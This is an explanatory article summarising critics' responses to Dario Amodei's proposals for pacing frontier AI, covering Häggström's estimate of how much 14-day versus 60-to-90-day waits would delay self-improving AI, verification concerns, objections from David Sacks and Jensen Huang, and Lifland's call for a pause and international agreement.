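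Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days badly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days, as in Anthropic's voluntary version, would add at most 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal proposal, would add 12 to 18 months, about as long as Amodei says he needs. On these assumptions, the legal proposal could achieve its purpose, but the voluntary version could not. Even the longer waits would delay progress by less than 12 to 18 months if the previous model continued the research in the meantime.

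Checking is also a problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could verify both if they had enough access.

Other critics think Amodei wants too much control. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, accuses him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replies that he tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and exempt smaller ones. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, objected to Amodei's warnings before either essay was published. At a Paris conference in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says and that people who want AI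 to be safe should develop it in the open. Huang's argument supports disclosure but not slower development.

Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had already argued in June that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for dangers, including automated research. Self-policing lets companies adapt quickly, but a company that slows down voluntarily can lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not acting alone.

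The same problem exists between countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would need a test for when a system is too powerful and would have to apply before the system reached that point, so it would depend on the same uncertain forecasts as the companies' thresholds.
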